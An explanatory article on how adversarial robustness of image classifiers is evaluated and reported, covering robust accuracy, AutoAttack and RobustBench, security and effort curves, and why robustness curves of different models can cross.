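# Security curves and grids of attacks in reporting adversarial robustness

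## What does a single robust-accuracy figure leave out?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause an error. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, though people still see a cat. Papers that propose a defense usually sum up its strength in one percentage, the robust accuracy.

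That percentage means something only within a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker free of all limits could simply swap the picture for another. In the usual setting the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model (researchers call this white-box access) and may change the image only slightly. Four norms serve to measure "slightly":

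- ℓ0 counts how many pixels or input values change.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) notes that the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes. The attacker may change all 3,072 color values of an image, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

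Robust accuracy is the fraction of examples that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

The word "every" is what makes this quantity hard to measure.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

One can estimate ordinary accuracy by running the model on a sample of images and counting the correct answers, but random sampling can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, though an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. Calculating the worst case exactly is also impractical for large models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues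 note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network.

So researchers run an attack, which searches for an allowed change to the image that makes the classifier wrong. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the original image and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, moves any value outside the limit to the nearest allowed one, and repeats.

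If an attack finds an allowed perturbation that makes the model mislabel an image, the model is not robust on that image. A harmful perturbation may still exist when the attack finds none, but the published figure counts the image as robust anyway. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the examples tested. Certification gives a lower bound, the fraction of examples for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed perturbation causes a wrong label.

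The two ends can lie close together. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 93% for the leaders. Provable accuracy is often far below the true value, especially for models that weren't trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues report only the upper end.

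### The choices behind one figure

Suppose a paper reports that a model keeps 60% accuracy under attack. That figure depends on the norm and ε, the attack algorithm, the loss that the attack is meant to raise, the step size, the number of steps, and the number of restarts from fresh starting points. It also depends on which test images were attacked (a small subset adds sampling error) and, if several attacks were run, on how their results were combined.

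Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that a seemingly technical choice, the attack's loss function, can decide the outcome of an evaluation. Most PGD attacks use cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the model is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw output scores by a large constant produces such confidence without changing any predicted label, so a model can look robust just because of the scale of its outputs.

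Croce and Hein found this in a published defense that controls the network's "level sets". Its cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, so an attack using that loss left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images. The same search algorithm lowered accuracy to 41.16% when it used their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Rescaling the outputs multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

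Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many open decisions in collecting and analyzing data. They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add observations, control for gender and drop a condition. With a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a researcher who used all four freedoms would find a "significant" result 61% of the time. This can happen without cheating. Simmons and colleagues trace the behavior to uncertainty about which decision is best, combined with the wish for a particular result. Across about 30 articles, they found that reaction times were counted as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and none of these cut-offs was necessarily wrong.

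A single robust-accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the attack used 20 steps or 200, or one restart or fifty. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so any weakness in it can only raise the figure for the images tested. The people who run the attack are usually the people who built the defense, and a badly tuned attack gives them a higher figure, which is easier to publish.

This problem remains even when researchers act in good faith. Carlini and colleagues describe how researchers who have worked hard on a defense easily come to believe in it, especially when the standard attacks fail. That is when they should try as hard as they can to break it. Running those attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned the settings against older defenses. Carlini and colleagues ask instead for an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense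 under test. Researchers must still decide when to stop strengthening that attack. Simmons and colleagues showed that checking for significance after each new observation, and stopping at the first significant result, can raise the false-positive rate to 22%. A defender could similarly stop strengthening the attack while the robust accuracy still looks good.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench fixed

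Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that authors would no longer choose most of these settings themselves. It is an ensemble of four attacks with the same settings for every model. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with large steps and halves them at set checkpoints if too few recent steps have raised the loss. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses DLR and targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

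They ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception it was only 0.03 points higher, and the published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts, which took far more computation. They did not adjust the ensemble for any particular defense, so the results are strong evidence that overestimated robustness was a general problem. On many models the three gradient-based attacks give results within a few points of each other, as they do below for a defense that trains with extra unlabeled images. On others, such as adversarial interpolation training, the level-set defense and k-winners-take-all (which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer), the results differ widely.

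| Defense (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
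| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

No single attack would have been safe to rely on. FAB did not break any additional images of the k-winners-take-all model, on which Square Attack was the strongest of the four. How the results are combined also matters. For adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy averages 53.7% across the four attacks, but only 36.45% of the images survive all of them, and this lower figure is the model's accuracy against an attacker who can try all four.

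RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on this procedure. Its organizers run AutoAttack themselves, independently of the defense's developers, at ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on the larger ImageNet. They exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with randomness in their predictions, and those that run an optimization loop for each prediction, because standard attacks tend to fail on such models whether or not the models are robust. Croce and colleagues concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they put reliable evaluation ahead of openness to every kind of defense.

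A fixed ensemble of attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the RobustBench leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The Stable Neural ODE defense scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it fifth, but it ranks sixteenth because perturbations transferred from the model it was built from cut its accuracy to 64.20%. MeanSparse, an operator added to a trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure in the table, and 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the operator. RobustBench therefore ranks it second, while Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack column and calls it the most robust.

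RobustBench remains a reference point in 2026, though it seems to have stopped growing. Bunzel counts 186 robust models in four tracks, 98 of them on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞. In April 2026, a 2024 model led that track with 73.71% robust accuracy, and no entry was newer than 2024. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, listed no changes to the project's code since 31 March 2025.

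Researchers who use the standard sometimes change choices it had fixed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter for the models under test and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's. The paper evaluates its baselines the same way, so comparisons within it are fair. Comparisons with numbers from elsewhere are less reliable, because half a point is more than the gap between fourth and fifth place on CIFAR-10.

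The standard also keeps other choices fixed. A score at 8/255 does not show how the model fares at 4/255 or 12/255, so two models could tie at 60% even if one of them collapses just beyond the limit. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use 0.031, about 7.9/255, and are ranked with the rest. ℓ0 and ℓ1 have no leaderboard. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the pool of attacks and its search budget (the queries, steps or restarts the attacker may use) are fixed as well, so a user with more computing power cannot tighten the estimate within the standard procedure. They also observe that a high score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack alone cannot show how far its result is from what other attacks would find.

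### Curves and grids

Two fuller forms of reporting show how these fixed choices affect the result. A security curve plots robust accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes instead of reporting it at a single ε, and an effort curve plots it against search budget. An attack grid gives the result for every combination of a stated set of attack configurations. Similarly, multiverse analysis in statistics reports the results of every reasonable way of analyzing one dataset.

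Anyone reporting a security curve or a grid of attacks must still choose which attacks to include, how far the axes run, which number to use as a summary and which examples to test. The main question about both forms is whether they remove cherry-picking or move it to those choices. The answer depends largely on whether curves can rank models when they cross, whether it makes sense to show weak attacks beside strong ones when a real attacker would use only the strongest, and how large a difference a few hundred test images can establish.

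## How is a security curve drawn, and what can it reveal?

A security curve rests on one number for each test image: the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. Call this distance d(x) for an image x. Robust accuracy at any perturbation size is then the share of images with a larger distance:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) × (number of images x for which d(x) > ε)

An image that the classifier mislabels even when unperturbed has distance 0, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy. It can only stay level or fall as ε grows. Nobody can compute the true smallest distances for a large network, so Scionis and colleagues separate the ideal curve, which would use them, from the empirical curve, which uses the distances an attack finds. Because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the empirical curve lies on or above the ideal one at every ε.

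Suppose an attack on model A is run on ten images and finds distances of 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20, in units of 1/255. Nine of them exceed 0, so accuracy without an attack is 90%. Five exceed 8, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is 50%.

| ε (units of 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a larger distance | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

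A leaderboard that tests at 8/255 would report only the 50% accuracy. The curve also shows that the model's accuracy is 70% at 4/255 and 20% at 12/255. With ten images, the curve falls in steps of ten percentage points, one at each distance, but with 10,000 it looks smooth.

Papers plot different quantities. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error, so the curve rises rather than falls as larger perturbations are allowed. The paper also defines a margin curve, which plots the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation changes the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Every model's margin curve starts at zero, so it shows stability separately from ordinary accuracy.

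Attack success rate also has two definitions. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the number of images the model got right before the attack, at least for attacks that accept any wrong label. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by the total number of images. At 8/255, the attack on model A has broken four of the nine images the model first got right, so its success rate is 44% by the first definition. By the second it is 50%, or five of ten, because the image that was wrong from the start also counts as a success.

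### Two ways to find the distances

The cheaper way is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation directly. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, build on one called fast minimum-norm (FMN). It keeps track of a perturbation and of a limit on the perturbation's size, and repeats these steps:

1. If the perturbed image currently fools the classifier, FMN lowers the limit by a few percent. If not, it raises the limit by the same percentage.
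2. It moves the perturbation one step, much as PGD does, and keeps it inside the new limit.

The percentage shrinks over the run, so the search settles close to the boundary where the label changes. FMN then returns the smallest perturbation it found that changes the label. After one run per image, a researcher sorts the distances and reads off the accuracy at every ε. Half the images are misclassified at the median distance, which is 8/255 for model A.

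PGD and other fixed-size attacks show only whether an attack succeeds at one chosen ε. The simplest way to draw a curve with them is to rerun the attack for every point on the horizontal axis. Carlini and colleagues instead recommend a binary search for each image. For the image with distance 9 in model A, a search over the range from 0 to 16 fails at 8, then succeeds at 12, 10 and 9, so four runs place the distance between 8 and 9. Dong and colleagues drew their curves this way for the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same as PGD without the random start. In white-box tests, they ran BIM for 20 iterations at each size.

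Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one size would succeed at every larger size. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger limit also permits every smaller perturbation, but it may not be true of a real one. If the attack on an image would succeed at 6/255 but fails at 8/255, the search moves upward and never tries 6/255. The recorded distance is then too large, and the curve is too high.

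With either construction, the curve's accuracy depends on the attack and its code. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 attacks on nine networks. It scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the lowest curve that all the attacks together produce, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with one software library's code and 26% with another's. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two careful researchers could therefore publish very different curves for the same model and the same named attack.

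Tuning the attack to each model helps, and Mura and colleagues automate the tuning. Their method tries different losses, optimizers and step-size schedules and keeps the settings with the lowest median distance. They warn that the best settings may differ between models, so each model needs its own search. But the median is only one point on the curve, and the settings that lower it most may not be the strongest at small ε.

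Each security curve is also drawn for one norm, and its shape can be a poor guide to the shape of the curve in another. For a linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of w·x + b, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. Göpfert and colleagues show that the distance from an input to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a constant that depends on w and the norm, so a change of norm multiplies every distance by the same factor. With a curved boundary, the shape itself can change. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 curve for these points jumps from no errors to all errors at ε = 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in several steps.

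### Spam filters and the first systematic curves

Researchers plotted performance against attack strength before they attacked deep networks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned this scattered practice into a general procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014). A designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, simulates the best attack under those assumptions, and repeats the test as the attacker's abilities grow.

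Their first example was a choice between spam filters. They trained eight linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and a logistic regression model at each of four vocabulary sizes (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words). They used the first 10,000 emails by date from the public TREC 2007 collection for training and the next 10,000 for testing. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could change up to n_max words in each spam message, either by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or by disguising words typical of spam. n_max is therefore a perturbation size measured in ℓ0, the number of changed features.

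A linear filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, so the best attack is easy to compute. The spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight and makes each change that lowers the spam score until the allowance runs out. No other choice of n_max words would lower the score further. The resulting curves are exact for those emails and that threat model, whereas an attack on a deep network gives only an upper bound. The main simplification is that Biggio and colleagues edited the lists of words that represent the emails, not the emails themselves, which assumes that a spammer can add or disguise any word.

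They measured performance by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. A ROC curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail wrongly blocked. With n_max = 0 the eight models performed very similarly, so a designer who looked only at ordinary performance could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every n_max. But with every model, all the test spam passed as legitimate after 30 to 50 changed words, depending on the model.

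The horizontal axis can also measure the share of the training data that is malicious. In another example, Biggio and colleagues studied an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like, when an attacker can slip malicious samples into its training data. They compared two values of a setting, γ, that controls how tightly the detector fits that data. The tighter fit, γ = 0.5, was slightly better without an attack but did worse once about 1% of the training data was malicious. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the malicious share passed 30%. The two curves cross, so the better choice depends on how much of the training data the designer expects an attacker to control.

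### The dispute over minimal perturbations

In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) made these "security evaluation curves" a central recommendation. They also rejected the idea that the perturbation should be as small as possible, which they called the main misconception about adversarial examples. The idea came from early work on deep networks, which studied how unstable the networks were by looking for the smallest change that flips a label. Biggio and Roli argued that an attacker who may change an image by up to ε would use the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, rather than stop at the decision boundary. Their maximum-confidence attack therefore maximizes how far the highest wrong-class score exceeds the correct class's score, within a fixed distance limit.

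They gave two reasons for testing this way. First, a curve from maximum-confidence attacks supports a statement about the worst case, for example that noise no larger than ε lowers accuracy by no more than a certain amount. Strictly, this holds only if the attack finds every error. Minimal perturbations, they wrote, support only a statement about an average level of noise. Second, they pointed to Carlini and Wagner, who had used high-confidence attacks to break several defenses against minimal perturbations.

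The argument about averages applies to papers that report only a mean distance, not to a curve. For the image in model A with distance 9, a minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation of size 9, just large enough to change the label, while a maximum-confidence attack with an allowance of 16 uses all 16 and produces a confident error. Both attacks show that the model can be made to misclassify the image at ε = 16. If any wrong label counts as success, the smallest distances determine the worst case at every ε. Biggio and Roli have in effect accepted this, since both co-wrote *HO-FMN* and *Adversarial Frontiers*, which draw their curves with minimum-norm attacks.

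The model's confidence in a wrong label still matters when misclassification alone is not enough for an attack to succeed. Some systems refuse to classify inputs that look abnormal, and they may refuse an image that has only just crossed the boundary but accept a more heavily altered one. *Wild Patterns* reports that in a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognizes 28 kinds of object, rejecting unusual inputs helped only against small perturbations. With larger perturbations, the network's internal features for the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class. High-confidence examples are also more likely to work on other models. In both situations, a minimum-norm attack can still produce a valid curve, but only if it measures the smallest perturbation that defeats the complete system, including any detector.

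### Impossible shapes

A security curve can reveal a broken attack because some shapes cannot be right. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five signs that a defense hides the gradient from an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Two of them concern the curve: the attack's success does not rise with ε, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to reach 100% success. Carlini and colleagues included both in their 2019 guidelines.

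Success should not fall as ε grows, because every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255. If an attack succeeds less often with the larger allowance, it has missed perturbations that would have worked. The guidelines call for a strict increase, which is slightly more than this reasoning requires. Model A's curve is level between 14/255 and 20/255 because no image has a distance between those values. A long level stretch on thousands of images is harder to explain this way.

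The curve must also fall to zero, since an attacker without limits can replace the image with one of a different class. Well before that point, accuracy should be no better than guessing. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an allowance of half the pixel range can turn any image into the same solid gray, from which no classifier can recover the label. Carlini and colleagues give another limit for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar digit with a different label is below 9, so a claim that attacks need a larger median distance must be false. A curve that stops at 16/255 may not show that accuracy levels off above zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to extend the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%.

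Such a floor is easy to produce. If the attack got no usable gradient on two of model A's ten images, it would find no adversarial example for either, and accuracy would level off at 20% however large ε became. An unsuitable step size can have a similar effect. Twenty steps of 1/255 move a pixel by at most 20/255, so the attack cannot use the whole of a 32/255 allowance. Dong and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by setting BIM's step to 0.15ε, so that 20 steps could cover 3ε for any ε.

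The published defense AI-Guardian shows how much the checks can catch. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), its developers reported that attacks stayed below 30% success even at an ℓ∞ size of 2.0, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. In their plots, success also fell in several places as ε rose. On MNIST, APGD succeeded 20% of the time at 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. A working attack cannot fail so often at 2.0 or become less successful as ε rises, and a reader could have seen both problems from the plots alone. A new attack designed for the defense then made the official models give a label of the attacker's choice 92% of the time at a size of 0.25, and cut their accuracy to 0%.

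For comparison, *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a curve with a healthy shape. Accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. The paper also checks the other warning signs. Accuracy is 76.31% under single-step PGD, so more steps make the attack stronger, as they should. Accuracy is 59.17% on adversarial examples made on a different model, so attacking without access to the model is weaker than attacking with it.

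### What a healthy shape can hide

The paper concludes from these results that its method does not obfuscate gradients. The checks cannot establish this, because they only catch attacks that fail outright. Suppose a weak attack on model A finds a successful perturbation for every image, but each is twice as large as necessary. Its distances are 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 18, 20, 24, 28 and 40. The curve starts at 90%, never rises and reaches zero at 40/255, so it passes both checks. Yet it shows a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255, when the better attack has already shown that the true value is at most 50%.

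*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) applied all five of the 2018 checks to four published defenses with overestimated robustness and found no clear warning sign in any of them. Against one of them, Sense, the unlimited attack reached 100% success, PGD beat a single-step attack by 40.14% to 27.29%, and random sampling found nothing. AutoAttack cut the reported accuracy of another, adversarial interpolation, by more than 30 points, an error that did not show in the shape of the curve.

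*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a similar failure with a defense that injects random noise into the network. The defense shows none of the five signs but is still vulnerable to an attack that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. The paper objects to the habit of treating a clean result on the list as proof that a defense is sound. Athalye and colleagues had already said that their list might not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some worthless defenses to satisfy all of it, and note that some of the strongest defenses do not.

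Some ways of drawing the curve also make it useless for checking that an attack succeeds more often as ε grows. A curve built from one distance per image can never rise with ε, because ρ(ε) counts the images whose distance is above ε, and fewer remain as ε increases. Minimum-norm attacks and binary searches therefore pass the check automatically, however bad they are. The check is informative only when the researcher runs the attack separately at each ε and plots the raw results. The attack's failure was visible in AI-Guardian's curves because successes at smaller sizes had not been carried over to larger ones. Carrying them over is correct if the aim is the best estimate of robustness, but it removes the evidence that the attack was failing. A paper can print both versions with almost no extra work.

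### Curves against effort

An effort curve shows how accuracy changes as the attack's search budget grows and ε stays fixed. Dong and colleagues used it alongside the security curve in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They measured effort in iterations for attacks that use gradients and in queries for attacks that see only the model's outputs. For ℓ∞ attacks, they fixed ε at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. They added the effort curve because two models can end at the same accuracy but differ in how hard they are to break. For example, the same attack may reduce one model's accuracy to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100.

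The value of this resistance depends on the threat model. If attackers must pay for each query to a company's server, or can send only a limited number, the whole curve matters. An attacker with a copy of the model has no comparable limits. Carlini and colleagues point out that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker to compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. For such an attacker, only the far end of the curve matters, and the rest shows whether the researcher ran the attack for long enough.

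Carlini and colleagues use the effort curve to check whether an attack has run for enough iterations. Success should level off as iterations increase, and if it is still rising, the attack needs more. Their quick check is to double the number of iterations and see whether the result changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. Attacks that only query the model often need far more, sometimes over 100,000 queries. The number needed also tends to grow with ε, so a setting that converges at 4/255 may not converge at 16/255. An effort curve at one ε therefore doesn't establish that the attack has converged across a whole security curve.

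A plateau means that this attack, with this loss and these settings, has stopped finding new errors, though there may still be many it cannot find. Against the level-set defense from the previous section, extra steps with the cross-entropy loss would have changed little, so an effort curve would have looked flat, but changing the loss cut accuracy by almost half. A plateau may also be temporary. Carlini and colleagues cite a case in which white-box gradient descent needed a million iterations, and doubling from 20 to 40 would be unlikely to reveal that more were needed.

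Different attacks can give very different results against the same defense, as Dong and colleagues found for random self-ensemble (RSE), which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. The table compares RSE with adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images. NES, SPSA and NAttack use only the model's output scores, and each was allowed up to 20,000 queries per image. BIM had full access to the model and, against RSE, averaged the gradient over the noise.

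| Attack (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Accuracy of RSE | Accuracy of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 79.7% | 65.5% |
| SPSA | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| NAttack | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| BIM | 23.5% | 48.3% |

NES estimates a gradient by comparing the model's scores at pairs of slightly different inputs. Dong and colleagues think that the randomness in RSE's predictions makes these estimates useless. NAttack instead learns a distribution of promising perturbations around the image, and it does much better with the same number of queries. Judged by NES alone, RSE would be the more robust of the two models by 14 points, but under BIM it is behind by 25. The median distance for RSE also falls, from 0.293 of the pixel range under NES to 0.018 under BIM. Finding this out required a different attack, because no extension of the NES curve could have shown it.

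Effort curves for different attacks are also hard to compare, because a step of one attack may take far more computation than a step of another. In this benchmark, each NES step used 100 pairs of inputs, or 200 queries, so 20,000 queries allowed about 100 steps. Some attacks also restart internally, which an iteration count leaves out. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* therefore count every forward pass, which computes the model's output, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. AttackBench also keeps the best perturbation found so far instead of the last one, so extra effort never makes an attack look weaker. Evaluations of language models usually use a cruder unit, the number of attempts at the same harmful request.

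## Can curves rank models when they cross?

A security curve shows more than a single figure, but anyone choosing between two models still has to decide which curve is better. That is easy when one curve lies above the other at every ε. Suppose instead that an attack on model B, using the same ten images used for model A, finds distances of 0, 0, 6, 7, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10, in units of 1/255.

| ε (units of 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
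|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model A starts ahead because it misclassifies one unperturbed image, while B misclassifies two. B leads from 3/255 until just below 9/255, and A leads from there on. A leaderboard at 8/255 would put B first by 10 points, and one at 12/255 would put A first by 20. Both would be correct, so an author free to pick ε could put either model first.

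### Crossings in theory and in trained models

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite, disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every size in the first set and the other is more robust at every size in the second.

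The proof uses only points on a line. Each classifier has one cut-off and assigns class 0 to everything on its left and class 1 to everything on its right. All the class 0 points lie to the left of both cut-offs and all the class 1 points to the right of both, so neither classifier makes a mistake without an attack. The cut-offs are too far apart for any allowed perturbation to carry a point from one to the other. The classifier with the left cut-off can therefore fail only on class 0 points, and the one with the right cut-off only on class 1 points. Because each curve depends on the points of only one class, moving those points can put its steps wherever they are needed without changing the other curve.

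Suppose the "left" classifier should win at sizes 2 and 6 and the "right" classifier at 4 and 8. Put the cut-offs at −8 and +8. Place two class 0 points at −11 and two at −15, which are 3 and 7 away from the left cut-off. Place one class 1 point at 9 and two at 13, which are 1 and 5 away from the right cut-off. The lead then changes at every step:

| ε | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier: points still correct | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
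| Right classifier: points still correct | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The theorem shows that this can happen with specially constructed data, but not how often it happens with real models. Risse and colleagues therefore also compared five published CIFAR-10 models, all small convolutional networks, on the full test set. The table below converts their reported error rates to robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm. Robust-loss training lowers a provable bound on the error, and margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

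| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. It misses third place at 8/255 by only one percentage point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of robust-loss training to 19 points behind. All three perturbation sizes are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use. The comparison is a fairer test of the models than of the training methods, because the developers trained these networks for different threat models.

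Training for one ε may help to produce crossings. Risse and colleagues examined two models trained by the margin-plus-adversarial method at ε = 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing. The slope of each model's curve changes at about 0.1, which they suggest could be a sign of overfitting. A training method that moves the decision boundary just past the tested perturbation size scores well at that size but may offer little protection against larger perturbations.

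Dong and colleagues found that the curves of two stronger CIFAR-10 defenses cross. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, is more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The reversal matters less because it occurs at such a large perturbation. The median perturbation BIM needs to cause an error is 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for ordinary adversarial training, so 0.15 is at least four times the size that causes errors on half the images. Someone concerned about small perturbations would choose TRADES despite the crossing. Dong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a comparison at one perturbation size is not enough to show that one defense is better, and they urged researchers to report results mainly as curves.

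Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation size, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range.

### Crossings that appear in one norm and not another

A crossing found under one norm may be absent under another, even for linear classifiers. Changing the norm stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve by a factor that depends on its weights, so two classifiers' curves can change by different amounts. With weights (1, 0), which use only one of two input values, the distance to the boundary is the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With weights (1, 1), the ℓ∞ distance is about 71% of the ℓ2 distance, because an ℓ∞ attacker can move both values by the full allowance. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ therefore compresses the second classifier's curve by about 29% and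 leaves the first unchanged, which can create or remove a crossing. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

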